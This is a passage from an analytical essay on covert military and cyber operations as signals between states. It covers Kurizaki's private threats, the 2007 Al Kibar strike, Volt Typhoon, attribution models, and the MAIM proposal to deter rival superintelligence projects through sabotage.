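Schuessler doubts that escalation explains as much as Carson thinks. The theory holds only if a larger war would be so destructive that every major power wants to avoid it, yet is likely enough that they all worry about it. Schuessler asks why hawks have so much influence, and why rivals find it so hard to tell each other that they want limits, if a larger war would be so bad for everyone. Carson replies that governments can lose control of escalation through a series of retaliatory steps, even if no one intended a large war.

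Schuessler himself attributes the secrecy to the moderate interests at stake. The major powers cared enough to intervene but could accept losing these wars, "which is why they waged them in secret". He doesn't expect the same behaviour in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where the stakes would be much higher.

If he is right, a target will struggle to tell restraint from weakness. A government that hides its pilots because it fears a world war may behave for years just like one that hides them because it doesn't care enough to risk one. They would differ if their side started losing. The government that cares less would probably accept defeat, while the other might drop the secrecy and fight openly. A rival that takes secrecy as proof that it can safely raise the pressure may learn too late that its opponent is willing to fight.

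Dan Reiter, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, argues that the choice between covert and open intervention depends on what the mission requires, because a state can hide only a fairly small force. In October 1950, United Nations forces had overrun North Korea and American troops threatened the Chinese border. China could not achieve its aims with a force small enough to hide, so it intervened on a huge scale and called the soldiers "volunteers". In Vietnam, the Soviet Union could keep its role limited and covert partly because North Vietnam was holding its own. The secrecy that American leaders took as a sign of Soviet restraint might only have reflected the small size of the mission. Carson agrees that logistics affect what a state can hide.

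Reiter also warns that the surviving evidence is patchy, especially for small or recent interventions and for those by authoritarian governments. Even for Vietnam, historians lack reliable figures on how many Soviet troops took part or died. Jessica Weeks, the third reviewer, adds that leaders partly choose how much risk of escalation to take. Dictators may be more willing than democratic leaders both to take military risks and to act in secret. The type of government could therefore explain some of the apparent connection between dangerous situations and covert action. Carson replies that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all used covert intervention, and that an opponent's choices also affect the danger.

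### Denials that nobody believes

Reiter asks why a public denial matters when everyone knows what is going on. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, use the term "implausible deniability" for cases where the sponsor's role is apparent but the sponsor doesn't acknowledge it. By the mid-1960s, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, where at worst nobody could prove Britain's role, from "deniable" ones, where there might be some evidence against Britain but ministers judged that they could still deny its role in Parliament or at the United Nations. President Nasser of Egypt, the target of one deniable operation, sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret war against his forces in Yemen.

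Even when the target knows a denial is false, the denial can show that the sponsor won't force the issue in public. Cormac and Aldrich argue, for example, that non-acknowledgement helped defuse a crisis in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria.

A sponsor with expanding ambitions also benefits from denying its role. In Ukraine, according to Cormac and Aldrich, Russia's denials blurred the line between internal disorder and foreign intervention. More generally, they argue that unacknowledged action exploits slow decision-making in institutions like NATO, and they compare it to Thomas Schelling's "salami slicing", in which a state makes a series of gains, each too small to provoke a strong response. So the denial on its own is poor evidence of restraint. The target can learn more by watching whether the sponsor keeps to the same limits, as Soviet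 pilots did in Korea when they stayed within roughly the same area for more than two years.

States have other reasons to deny what everyone knows they did. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina's argument that unacknowledged acts can't count as the state practice that forms customary international law. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, explains implausible deniability through the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences governments rely on for power. A sponsor concerned with the law or its supporters at home may not be sending the target any message.

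A half-kept secret also lets a state exaggerate its involvement. In 1980 Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was sending arms to Afghanistan. He thought a denial would "remove an incentive on the Soviet Union" to seek a political solution. Cormac and Aldrich note that Britain was therefore hinting at more aggressive covert action than it was carrying out. A rival that relies on such hints, rather than on the weapons it can count, may credit the sponsor with more resolve than its actions show.

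### Giving way in private

Most theories of public threats concentrate on the sender's voters. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, also considers the domestic audience of the government receiving the threat. A public threat makes it harder for the sender to back down, but also harder for the receiver to give way. A private threat is less believable because the sender risks less by bluffing, but the receiver can yield to it without its own public finding out. Kurizaki shows in a formal model that these effects can balance, so that a private threat with limited credibility is as compelling as a fully credible public one.

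Here is a much simpler version with invented numbers. Suppose the receiver loses 30 by giving up what is in dispute. If it refuses, it loses 100 in the resulting war if the sender meant the threat, and nothing if the sender was bluffing. Yielding to a public threat adds a loss of 40 from humiliation at home. Before any threat, the receiver thinks there is a 40% chance that the sender would fight.

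Only a sender willing to fight makes a public threat, because bluffing in public is too risky. The receiver therefore knows that refusing means war. It would lose 100 by refusing and 70 by yielding, so it yields. A bluffer can safely threaten in private, so after a private threat the receiver still puts the chance of war if it refuses at 40%. Its expected loss from refusing is now 40, but it would lose only 30 by yielding in private, so it yields again.

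| Starting chance that the sender would fight | Extra cost of yielding in public | Response to a public threat | Response to a private threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | Yields | Yields |
| 20% | 40 | Yields | Refuses |
| 40% | 80 | Refuses, and they fight | Yields |

The last row is the best case for secrecy. The receiver fully believes the public threat but fights anyway, because it would lose 110 by yielding in front of its own people. A private threat avoids the war even though it is less credible. But as the middle row shows, if the receiver doesn't already take the sender fairly seriously, a private threat fails where a public one would have worked.

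The private threat in this example provides no new evidence of resolve. The receiver learns from it what the sender wants and can concede quietly. Kurizaki's argument therefore supports secrecy as a way to get a concession much more than as a way to show resolve.

Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the Alaska boundary dispute. The United States and Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign relations, disagreed about where the Alaskan panhandle ended. In 1903 the question went to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one Briton. President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he was prepared to impose the American line if the tribunal failed. The British member, Lord Alverstone, voted with the Americans, and the United States won most of what it wanted.

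London could present the result as a legal decision. If Roosevelt had made the same threat in a speech, the vote would have looked much more like surrender. Canadians were still angry, which shows that keeping a threat private doesn't prevent all the political damage of giving way. The Americans also had a respectable legal case, so the vote alone doesn't prove that the threat worked.

### When the message is an attack

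Roosevelt could send his warning without damaging anything, but a covert attack harms the target before it can decide whether to yield. This difference changes Kurizaki's argument in several ways.

The attack should be more credible than words, because it costs money and risks retaliation. Suppose it raises the receiver's estimate that the sponsor would fight from 40% to 60%, so that refusing the sponsor's demand now carries an expected loss of 60. Yielding would be a loss of 30, but generals and ministers who know about the attack may be furious if the receiver yields, especially if people died. If their anger adds 20 to that loss, the total is 50 and the receiver still yields. If it adds 40, the total is 70 and the receiver refuses. The attack can therefore make the sponsor more believable and a concession less likely.

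Covert action is also harder to keep secret than a conversation between two governments, which stays hidden if nobody leaks it. An explosion may leave satellite images, damaged buildings and grieving families. The target's leaders need an explanation that fits whatever their public can see. Without one, they can't back down unnoticed, even if the sponsor never admits anything.

Most importantly, secrecy may let a target avoid retaliating without persuading it to concede anything. A government might call an explosion an accident and quietly start rebuilding. The sponsor would then have avoided a war but not changed the target's policy.

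### The reactor at Al Kibar

Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar in September 2007 could plausibly be read as a sign of weakness, as restraint or as an offer of a quiet exit. Makovsky (2012) reconstructed the decision in *The Silent Strike* from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. Many Israeli officials believed that Syria was less likely to retaliate if the attack attracted little attention. Psychologists who had studied President Bashar al-Assad for the Israeli military advised against claiming credit, so that he would keep what officials called a "zone of denial". Israel chose the narrower of two air-strike plans, and eight aircraft set out to drop 17 tons of explosives on the reactor.

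Syria's news agency announced that air defences had driven the Israelis away after they dropped munitions in deserted areas. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building, while his ambassador to the United Nations insisted that Israel had bombed nothing. Israel asked Egypt and Jordan not to comment, and Syria did not retaliate.

Israel's silence about the strike is better evidence of restraint than of weakness, since Israel accepted the risk of war and then tried to reduce it. Ministers approved the attack even though the cabinet's written resolution recognised that it might lead to war. A Syrian official could still have taken the silence for fear, and Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, had wanted to delay the strike so that the army could prepare for a Syrian response. The zone of denial gave Assad a way to avoid retaliating, but Israel was not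 using it to get him to give up the reactor, which it had already destroyed.

It is less certain that secrecy kept the peace, because Assad might have held back anyway. He had stayed out of Israel's war with Hezbollah the year before, and drawing attention to the strike would have exposed a reactor he was required to declare to international inspectors. According to Ynetnews, Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, expected Assad to start an all-out war if the United States bombed the site, and later said that his Israeli counterpart had been right to expect restraint. But Hayden's prediction was about an American attack, so Syria's response to an unclaimed Israeli strike doesn't really test it.

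Israel may also have had another audience. Cormac and Aldrich describe the strike as a demonstration of resolve to other potential proliferators, particularly Iran, and write that its deterrent value depended on Israeli denials being implausible. Such denials could still leave Assad his zone of denial, since he needed a story for Syrians, while Iran's leaders needed only to know who had carried out the strike. Outsiders found the purpose harder to guess. EBSCO's *Israeli Air Raid on Syria, September 6, 2007* reports that in February 2008 the journalist Seymour Hersh suggested the raid might have been a message to Syria, a message to Iran or a test of a new Syrian anti-aircraft system.

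## Cyber operations as private signals

The bombing of Al Kibar was obvious to Syria's leaders, but Iranian officials had much more trouble detecting Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant for more than a year. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky 2020), these officials blamed the malfunctions on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm because it was infecting computers worldwide. If Washington had meant Stuxnet to show its resolve, Iran would have missed the signal for as long as the worm went undetected.

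### What is different about an intrusion

Identifying who is behind an intrusion is often slow and difficult. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the US Department of Defense discovered intrusions into military networks, apparently from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. As Baliga and colleagues recount, the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. An American official who took the intrusions for an Iraqi warning would have been judging Saddam Hussein's resolve by something Iraq had not done.

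States also imitate each other on purpose. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses.

Slow or mistaken attribution mainly hurts intelligibility. A warning about a crisis in March does little good if the target doesn't identify the sponsor until September. Slow or mistaken attribution also hurts credibility if the sponsor expected to stay hidden, because it then didn't knowingly risk much retaliation.

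Spying and preparing for an attack can look alike too. An intruder who wants to read a water company's email and one who wants to stop its pumps may both start by stealing an administrator's password. Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*, a review of a book of that name, quotes the book's point that espionage gives a state both information and access for future actions. Governments expect their rivals to spy on them, so a target that finds an intruder may clean up its network without suspecting a warning, which is a failure of intelligibility. The signal also loses some credibility, since a state that would have broken in anyway for the intelligence reveals little about its resolve by doing so.

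When a state reveals that it has access to a rival's computer systems, it often loses that access. A state can parade a missile and still fire it later. But Neuman and Poznansky (2016) point out in *Swaggering in Cyberspace* that if a state threatens a cyberattack on the flood gates of a particular dam, the target can fix the software or disconnect the dam from the internet. The target then no longer believes the state can carry out the threat. A vaguer threat would protect the access but be harder for the target to understand.

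Finally, a government that already employs the hackers and owns the tools can often enter another poorly defended network cheaply. This makes the signal less credible, because under the sunk-cost model an irresolute state would do the same. Some operations are expensive. Stuxnet required detailed intelligence about Siemens controllers and Iranian enrichment practices, and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid took months of planning. But the target sees only the malicious code, not the work behind it.

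### Code for Russia to find

After Russian interference in the 2016 American presidential election campaign, Barack Obama's administration wanted to deter sabotage on election day and similar operations later. Carson discussed its response in Good Authority in June 2017, just after the *Washington Post* published a long account of the internal debate. The administration feared that a public confrontation would look partisan at home and escalate dangerously abroad. Officials drew up possible cyber, economic and diplomatic punishments, and Obama apparently gave Vladimir Putin a private warning that autumn.

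Some of the response was public. The government blamed Russia in October and later expelled Russian "diplomatic" personnel. On 29 December the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published malware samples and technical details, but the law review article *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* says their report offered little forensic evidence to confirm the October accusation.

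The secret part was the operation to implant code in sensitive Russian computer systems. American operators reportedly meant Russia to find the implants and conclude that Washington could do severe damage if the interference got worse. The details remain classified, so outsiders can't confirm how far the operation got.

Carson thinks it quite plausible that Moscow understood the signal. The designers had evidently considered how to make Russia notice the code without the public noticing it. Russian leaders could probably also tell which behaviour Washington wanted to stop, from the circumstances or private warnings. Washington and Moscow were openly quarrelling about one subject, whereas Nixon's 1969 nuclear alert could have concerned several disputes.

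Carson is less sure that the signal was credible. A single cyber operation seems to take few resources, so he looks for credibility in the risk it carried. Russian leaders may have seen the implants as a new level of American aggressiveness in cyberspace, which would suggest that Obama was willing to accept a harsher response. Or they may have seen the implants as a clever but empty "hello" from an outgoing president.

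The timing favours the dismissive interpretation. After January 2017, Donald Trump would decide whether to use the implants, and Moscow had little reason to assume that he would feel bound by his predecessor's secret warning. Russia could also remove any code it found, so the remaining threat came from code it had not found, and Russian leaders had to guess how much of that there was.

Carson suggests that cyber technology may be reviving covert coercion. The 2016 case shows that American officials were attracted to the idea, but it can't show that the idea works. To determine that, historians would need Russian records that let them separate the effect of the implants from that of the expulsions and Obama's private warning.

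### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

Volt Typhoon is security researchers' name for a Chinese campaign that broke into networks at American ports, water utilities, airports and other sites. The intrusions came years before any statement that might explain them. According to The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks*, US intelligence linked the campaign to China's military and concluded that the intruders were embedding themselves so that they could carry out swift, destructive attacks if a conflict began. Beijing usually blamed criminals or dismissed the accusations as exaggerated.

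At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials reportedly told members of the outgoing Biden administration that the Volt Typhoon cyber intrusions were linked to growing American support for Taiwan. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The *Wall Street Journal* described the meeting in April 2025, and the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes its account in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025).

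The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* describes the remarks as a first-of-its-kind signal that startled American officials who were used to hearing denials. SecurityWeek reports that American officials concluded after the meeting that China had meant the intrusions to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan.

The evidence for this account is thin. Cyber Daily traces it to two anonymous observers, and the published interpretation is American. China seems to have rejected it publicly. A reader posted a *Global Times* headline under Schneier's article in which the foreign ministry calls the report a "distortion of facts". The denial is weak evidence, since Beijing would have had reason to deny the story publicly whether or not its officials had hinted at the truth in private. A bigger problem is that the remarks were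 ambiguous and only "most" of the Americans in the room agreed about them. Officials who already considered Volt Typhoon Chinese may have read an admission into a noncommittal remark.

### Did the signal work only once China added words?

If the account is accurate, the Geneva remarks supplied two of the four steps by which a target understands a covert signal. American officials had already completed the other two by noticing the intrusions and attributing them to China, but they saw the intrusions as preparation for war rather than as a message. A military preparing to cut off a port's computers wants its code to stay hidden, and American analysts had no obvious reason to think that China wanted them to find it. Officials reportedly described the campaign as an attempt to frighten the United States only after the meeting.

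Outsiders could guess part of the purpose without the private remarks. According to Cyber Daily, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said in early 2025 that Volt Typhoon was clearly aimed at disrupting any American action in the region. But disrupting American forces on their way to Taiwan would be denial, while persuading Washington not to send them would be coercion, and the same code could serve either aim. China's private remarks are the main evidence that it also intended coercion, or at least had come to see the possibility.

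Chinese officials may have decided to use Volt Typhoon as a signal only after it was exposed. Hidden preparations lose some of their military value once they are discovered, and a government gives up little more by hinting that they were a warning. If the signal was an afterthought, the Geneva remarks are better evidence of how Beijing wanted Washington to see Volt Typhoon in December 2024 than of why China started it.

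The intrusions also made the Chinese claim more credible. Any Chinese government would like Washington to believe that it would take great risks over Taiwan, so a diplomat's word alone would have been little evidence that it would. The compromised water utilities were certainly evidence of capability. They were also some evidence of resolve, because years of preparation for a war are more useful to a state that expects to fight one. The evidence of resolve was not strong, since a cautious China might also want the option of attacking the utilities.

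So the words probably made the signal understandable, and the intrusions gave it what credibility it had. No published account shows that the signal changed American policy on Taiwan. As with the American implants in Russia, a warning based on discovered intrusions also loses force unless the target fears there are others.

### Poor signals, or signals with other uses?

Erica Lonergan, who earlier published as Erica Borghard, and Shawn Lonergan have developed much of the case against cyber signalling. Passchier (2020) explains that they applied four requirements of ordinary coercion to cyberspace: costs and benefits, credibility, communication and reassurance. Reassurance is harder in cyberspace because withdrawal is harder to see. A rival can watch warships return to port, but a government that promises to leave a power grid can't easily prove that it has removed all its code, so the rival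 may doubt that giving way will end the danger.

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan ask why cyberattacks have not led to severe escalation. Part of their answer is that a state may not have a suitable cyber capability at the moment it wants to retaliate, and that the effects are uncertain even when it does. This is good news for anyone worried about cyberwar. It is bad news for a state that wants to show resolve, because a sponsor accepts less danger by running an operation that is unlikely to escalate. (A target could still retaliate by other means. Israel bombed a building in 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers.)

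The Lonergans' book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, adds that a signal depends on a shared understanding of what it means, which states have often not developed for cyber operations. Secrecy, doubtful attribution and limited or temporary effects make signalling harder still. Carson and Yarhi-Milo could answer that states also had to learn how to interpret covert arms shipments. According to Lonergan (2022), the strategist Michael Fischerkeller expects similar learning online, where rivals in constant contact will gradually bargain their way, without explicit agreement, to a shared idea of acceptable behaviour. That might help a government recognise routine intrusions, but a warning would still have to stand out from them.

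The Lonergans think cyber operations can still be useful for communication. They argue that an ambiguous operation can satisfy a leader's supporters at home without committing the leader to escalation. This can help calm a crisis, which they also discuss in *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises* (2022). On this view, cyber operations convey restraint better than resolve, which is close to Carson's view of secrecy in limited wars.

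Neuman and Poznansky are more optimistic that cyber operations can signal resolve. They propose that a state privately tell its rival's leaders what it wants and, in the same message, reveal a flaw in their systems that they had not discovered. The rival can then repair the flaw, so the state gives up a way to attack. Neuman and Poznansky argue that this sacrifice shows resolve, hints at the state's other capabilities, and indicates how much it cares about its demand, since it could have revealed something less valuable. The rival can also give way quietly, because nobody has been hurt.

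Privately revealing an unused software flaw to a rival is closer to burning money than almost any other covert act, because it brings the sponsor no practical benefit. The sponsor also uses the private message to identify itself and state its demand.

But the rival has to know what the flaw was worth to the sponsor. Suppose access through the flaw is worth 15, enough to deter a bluffer in the earlier sunk-cost example. If the sponsor privately thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival will find and close the flaw within weeks anyway, it expects to lose only 3 by revealing it, and a bluffer would gladly do that. Neuman and Poznansky also say that the rival can be reasonably sure the sponsor's remaining weapons are at least as damaging as the one revealed. That seems too confident, because a state with only one good weapon might reveal it to look dangerous.

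They also acknowledge that revealing one flaw may expose other tools that depend on it, and that the rival may misread the disclosure. The demand also has to be modest, since in their example the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a power cut.

A sponsor can also decide after an operation how much to admit. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski 2016) compares three cases. China denied stealing the personal records of millions of American federal employees. Current and former American officials acknowledged Stuxnet, but only anonymously. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, openly advertised its attacks on American newspapers and companies. Perkoski and Poznansky later studied what they call voluntary attribution. They found that the decision to claim credit depends on the goals of the attack and the type of attacker, according to UConn Today's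 *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*. For example, states and terrorist groups face different choices about whether and how to claim an attack.

A sponsor can also tell one government, and no one else, that it was behind an operation, as China may have hesitantly done in Geneva.

Brown and Fazal, in *#SorryNotSorry* (2021), observe that states accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny responsibility. They refuse to comment, or issue a "non-denial denial" that sounds like a denial but isn't one. Brown and Fazal argue that by deliberately remaining a suspect, a state can influence what rivals think of its capability and resolve without the danger of an open admission. It can also make its allies look more capable.

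The argument is more persuasive for capability than for resolve. If nobody knows who disabled a network, every government that might have done it looks a little more skilled. But refusing to comment is easy, so a state that had no part in the operation can do it too, much as Lord Carrington let Moscow believe that Britain was doing more in Afghanistan than it was. And if a government never comments on accusations, a rival learns nothing from its silence about a particular one.

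Some American officials have preferred to disclose cyber operations publicly. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* contrasts the Obama administration's reluctance to discuss Stuxnet with the first Trump administration's readiness to let unnamed officials describe operations against Iran and Russia. Publicity makes a tool harder to use again, which is a sunk cost. When officials told reporters what they might do to Russian leaders if Moscow interfered in the 2020 election, they also tied the administration's hands. That may make the threat more credible, but it is no longer a private signal. The article leaves open whether the disclosures would deter anyone.

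The sceptics and optimists disagree less than it first appears, since few of them expect an intrusion to win a major concession by itself. Even *Cyber Strategy*, a book that treats cyber operations as a form of covert signalling, describes the effects as limited and argues that only expensive, complex attacks on an adversary's networks tend to coerce, Comment Central reports. The sceptics are more convincing about resolve when a sponsor stays silent and its operation is cheap. The optimists are right that a sponsor can send a message along with the operation, and can choose a sacrifice whose value the target can judge.

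### When better detection makes deterrence worse

Baliga and colleagues show that attribution depends not only on the attacker and the target but also on everyone else the target suspects. Their model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it decides whether to do so. Each attacker alone knows how much it would gain from an attack.

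The defender then sees some evidence, which may be misleading. It might see nothing unusual after an attack (a detection failure), see signs of an attack that never happened (a false alarm), or see signs that point to the wrong attacker (misidentification). If *a*ᵢ is the chance that attacker *i* struck, and *e*ᵢ is the chance that an attack by *i* would produce the evidence the defender sees, then the defender should believe that *i* is responsible with probability

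*a*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / (*a*₀*e*₀ + *a*₁*e*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*e*ₙ),

where *a*₀ is the chance that nobody attacked and *e*₀ is the chance of a false alarm that looks like this.

The defender benefits from punishing the right attacker but suffers a loss if it punishes an innocent suspect. If that loss is 1 and the benefit of retaliating is *y*, the defender retaliates only when it believes the probability of the suspect's guilt is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, that probability must be above 75%. An attacker strikes only if its gain, divided by the harm of being punished, exceeds the amount by which striking raises its chance of punishment.

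The attackers therefore affect each other even though none of them cares what the others do. Suppose two states are equally active and a piece of malware could equally well have come from either, with no chance of a false alarm. The defender is 50% sure about each. If one state doubles its attacks, the defender's suspicion of the other drops to 33%. The other state is now less likely to be punished for any attack it makes, so it attacks more as well. Baliga and colleagues conclude that the United States can't deter China and Russia well by concentrating on them alone, because more aggressive behaviour by anyone else makes Chinese and Russian attacks harder to attribute.

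Better detection strengthens deterrence if the defender can correctly identify who carried out the newly detected attacks, or if detection improves without changing how well the defender identifies attackers. Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. A defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it and being too unsure of the attacker's identity to retaliate, because the unclear case makes it harder to blame anyone else for similar attacks.

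Detecting more attacks can backfire when the attackers are hard to identify. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who was responsible. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then improves its detection and catches them all, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks.

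| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Israeli attacks that Iran detects | 67% | 100% |
| Iran's confidence that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| When Iran retaliates | After either kind | Never |
| Share of opportunities in which Israel attacks | 80% | 100% |
| Share of opportunities in which Saudi Arabia attacks | 50% | 100% |

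Iran can no longer be sure that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi, so it stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. Since some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran also becomes less sure that attacks that look Israeli are Israeli, and it stops retaliating after those too. The overall chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67%.

Seeking too much certainty can also hurt a defender. Suppose the United States retaliates against some attacks that come from North Korean servers, and then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When the code is present, the United States can be certain that North Korea attacked. But North Korean attacks don't always show the code, and when it is missing, American officials are more inclined to suspect a false alarm. In the paper's example, they retaliate less often in those cases, and North Korea attacks at 33% of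 its opportunities instead of 25%.

These results assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's detection is. Secretly improving detection can only help the defender. The defender can also do better by committing in advance to punish some attacks more often than it would otherwise want to, though not necessarily when the evidence is ambiguous. In a shorter essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three scholars recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't.

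### What the model implies for a state that wants to be recognised

Every attacker in the model prefers the defender to blame somebody else. A state sending a private signal wants the defender to know who did it, so it is hurt by the same effects that help a hidden attacker. If a third state becomes more active, the defender will be less likely to attribute a warning to its real sender. The sender may then have to leave clearer evidence or explain itself in words, even though its own behaviour hasn't changed.

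A sender can take advantage of the target's threshold for retaliation. A target that is 65% sure who was behind a cyber operation may take the warning seriously and still consider it too risky to strike back. But if the sender can count on the target's confidence staying in this range, it risks little by acting, which weakens the signal.

The example of the North Korean code also suggests that if a state always leaves a recognisable mark on intrusions it means as warnings, its rival will be more inclined to see unmarked ones as spying, an accident or someone else's work. That could help a government keep its messages separate from its other operations. But it could also give the government cover for unmarked attacks, so a careful rival wouldn't rely on the distinction for long.

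A recognisable mark also encourages forgery. In an extension of the model where one attacker can imitate others, it prefers to imitate states that are aggressive and whose attacks are easy to identify. Baliga and colleagues have in mind attackers who want to escape blame, but a third state could use the same trick to send a false warning in another government's name. Conspicuous American code in a Russian system might be a message from Washington, or it might have been planted by someone who wanted Moscow to think so. A private message from the American president would help Russian leaders tell the difference, because a forger could not easily fake one.

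## Would sabotage of an AI program be recognised as a message?

A government alarmed by a rival's AI research might try to warn it off with sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence based on that possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable any project to build it before the developers finished. If every government expects this, none gains by bidding for dominance.

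MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state sabotages a project to stop it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describes the proposal as an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities. The lower steps are mostly denial, since they work by wrecking the project whether or not the rival changes its mind. Covert sabotage may also leave the rival with much more doubt that it was attacked than a missile strike on a data centre would.

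### A known threat and a hidden act

Hendrycks and colleagues write that readiness to sabotage rival projects "must be common knowledge", not just something each side's intelligence service suspects. But they also point out that the unpredictability of training runs gives "cover to many cyberattacks". A target that can't tell sabotage from bad luck will miss any warning the saboteur meant to send.

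The two ideas are compatible up to a point. A railway can announce that plain-clothes inspectors ride its trains without identifying them, and the announcement alone will persuade some people to buy tickets. But an inspector has to show a badge to collect a fine. If money vanished from fare dodgers' pockets, they would blame pickpockets and keep dodging fares.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) tell critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". They are right about deterrence by denial. Suppose a project costs 40, is worth 100 if it succeeds, and normally has a 70% chance of success. The government behind it expects a net gain of 30. If it thinks rivals will cut the chance of success to 30%, it expects a loss of 10 and has no reason to start. It doesn't need to know which rival would interfere.

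In the same reply, Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that states use escalating interventions to "communicate rising discomfort" with a rival's activity. If all other communication fails, they say, early escalations "act as a message that a line has been crossed". This use of sabotage does depend on attribution, because a developer who knows only that somebody seems to be wrecking its training runs can't tell which state objects or which line it crossed.

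Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, lists a similar argument, that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, so Washington could learn where China's red lines were and negotiate before a war began. But the smallest attacks are also the easiest to mistake for accidents, and a target could suffer several without realising that they were part of an escalation. Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down if China sabotaged its AI projects at about 60%, but Washington would first have to recognise the sabotage as deliberate pressure.

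War games offer some weak evidence about what might happen instead. MIRI's essay reports that in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides continued at a slower pace. The essay adds that espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes had yet to halt AI development in any game its author had seen, though it acknowledges that the sample is limited. Although players aren't ministers, the games suggest that both sides could come to see covert sabotage as routine and plan for it, rather than treat it as a warning.

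### When a training run disappoints

To train a frontier model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model to fit the training data. Training can go badly for many innocent reasons, including faulty hardware, bad data, programming mistakes and promising ideas that don't work at full scale. It is also often unclear how good the result should have been. MIRI's essay notes that developers haven't been able to predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. When a model turns out worse than its developers hoped, their expectations may have been too high.

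The essay also points out, on the other side, that developers track a model's performance meticulously during the main phase of training, so they might well notice interference long before the end and go back to the last good version. But noticing a problem is easier than finding its cause. Engineers would look hard for a cause if a run collapsed overnight, while a slight loss of quality might only lead them to re-examine their own design.

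When a run fails, an accident can be a much more likely explanation than sabotage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose investigators at an AI company initially see a 5% chance that someone has sabotaged a given run. A sabotaged run fails 80% of the time, and an untouched one fails 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, they would expect 40 sabotaged failures and 285 ordinary ones, so a failure should raise their estimate only to about 12%.

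Now suppose that some saboteurs leave a deliberate mark, and that investigators find a mark in half of sabotaged failures. They also find what looks like a mark in 0.5% of the other failures.

| What the investigators know | Estimated chance of sabotage |
|---|---|
| The run has not finished | 5% |
| The run failed | 12% |
| The run failed, and they found a mark | 93% |
| The run failed, and they looked but found no mark | 7% |

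The 93% is only their confidence that somebody sabotaged the run. They would still have to work out who did it, whether it was meant as a message and what the sender wanted.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 5% of untouched runs failed, a failure alone would raise the estimate to 46%. The cover that Hendrycks and colleagues describe should therefore shrink as developers get better at predicting their results. Three failures in a row would raise the estimate to 50% if a saboteur would have attacked all three and untouched runs fail independently. In practice, untouched runs often don't fail independently, because one bad design or dataset can spoil several of them.

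Common knowledge of each side's readiness to sabotage should also make real sabotage easier to recognise, because investigators would have more reason to expect it. If they initially put the chance of sabotage at 30% instead of 5%, a failed run raises their estimate to 53%. But an accidental failure raises it by the same amount. A company that carries out ten runs without interference should expect about three to fail, and it would consider each of those failures more likely sabotage than not. A state that advertises its readiness will therefore probably get the blame for some accidents.

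Leaving a mark that reveals the sabotage also shortens the delay it causes, because engineers who know that someone interfered can throw out the affected work and return to an earlier copy. Accepting a shorter delay makes the signal more credible, since a state interested only in delay would have no reason to leave a mark. The sponsor therefore has to decide how much delay to give up to make the warning clear.

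### Stuxnet and the trouble with going unnoticed

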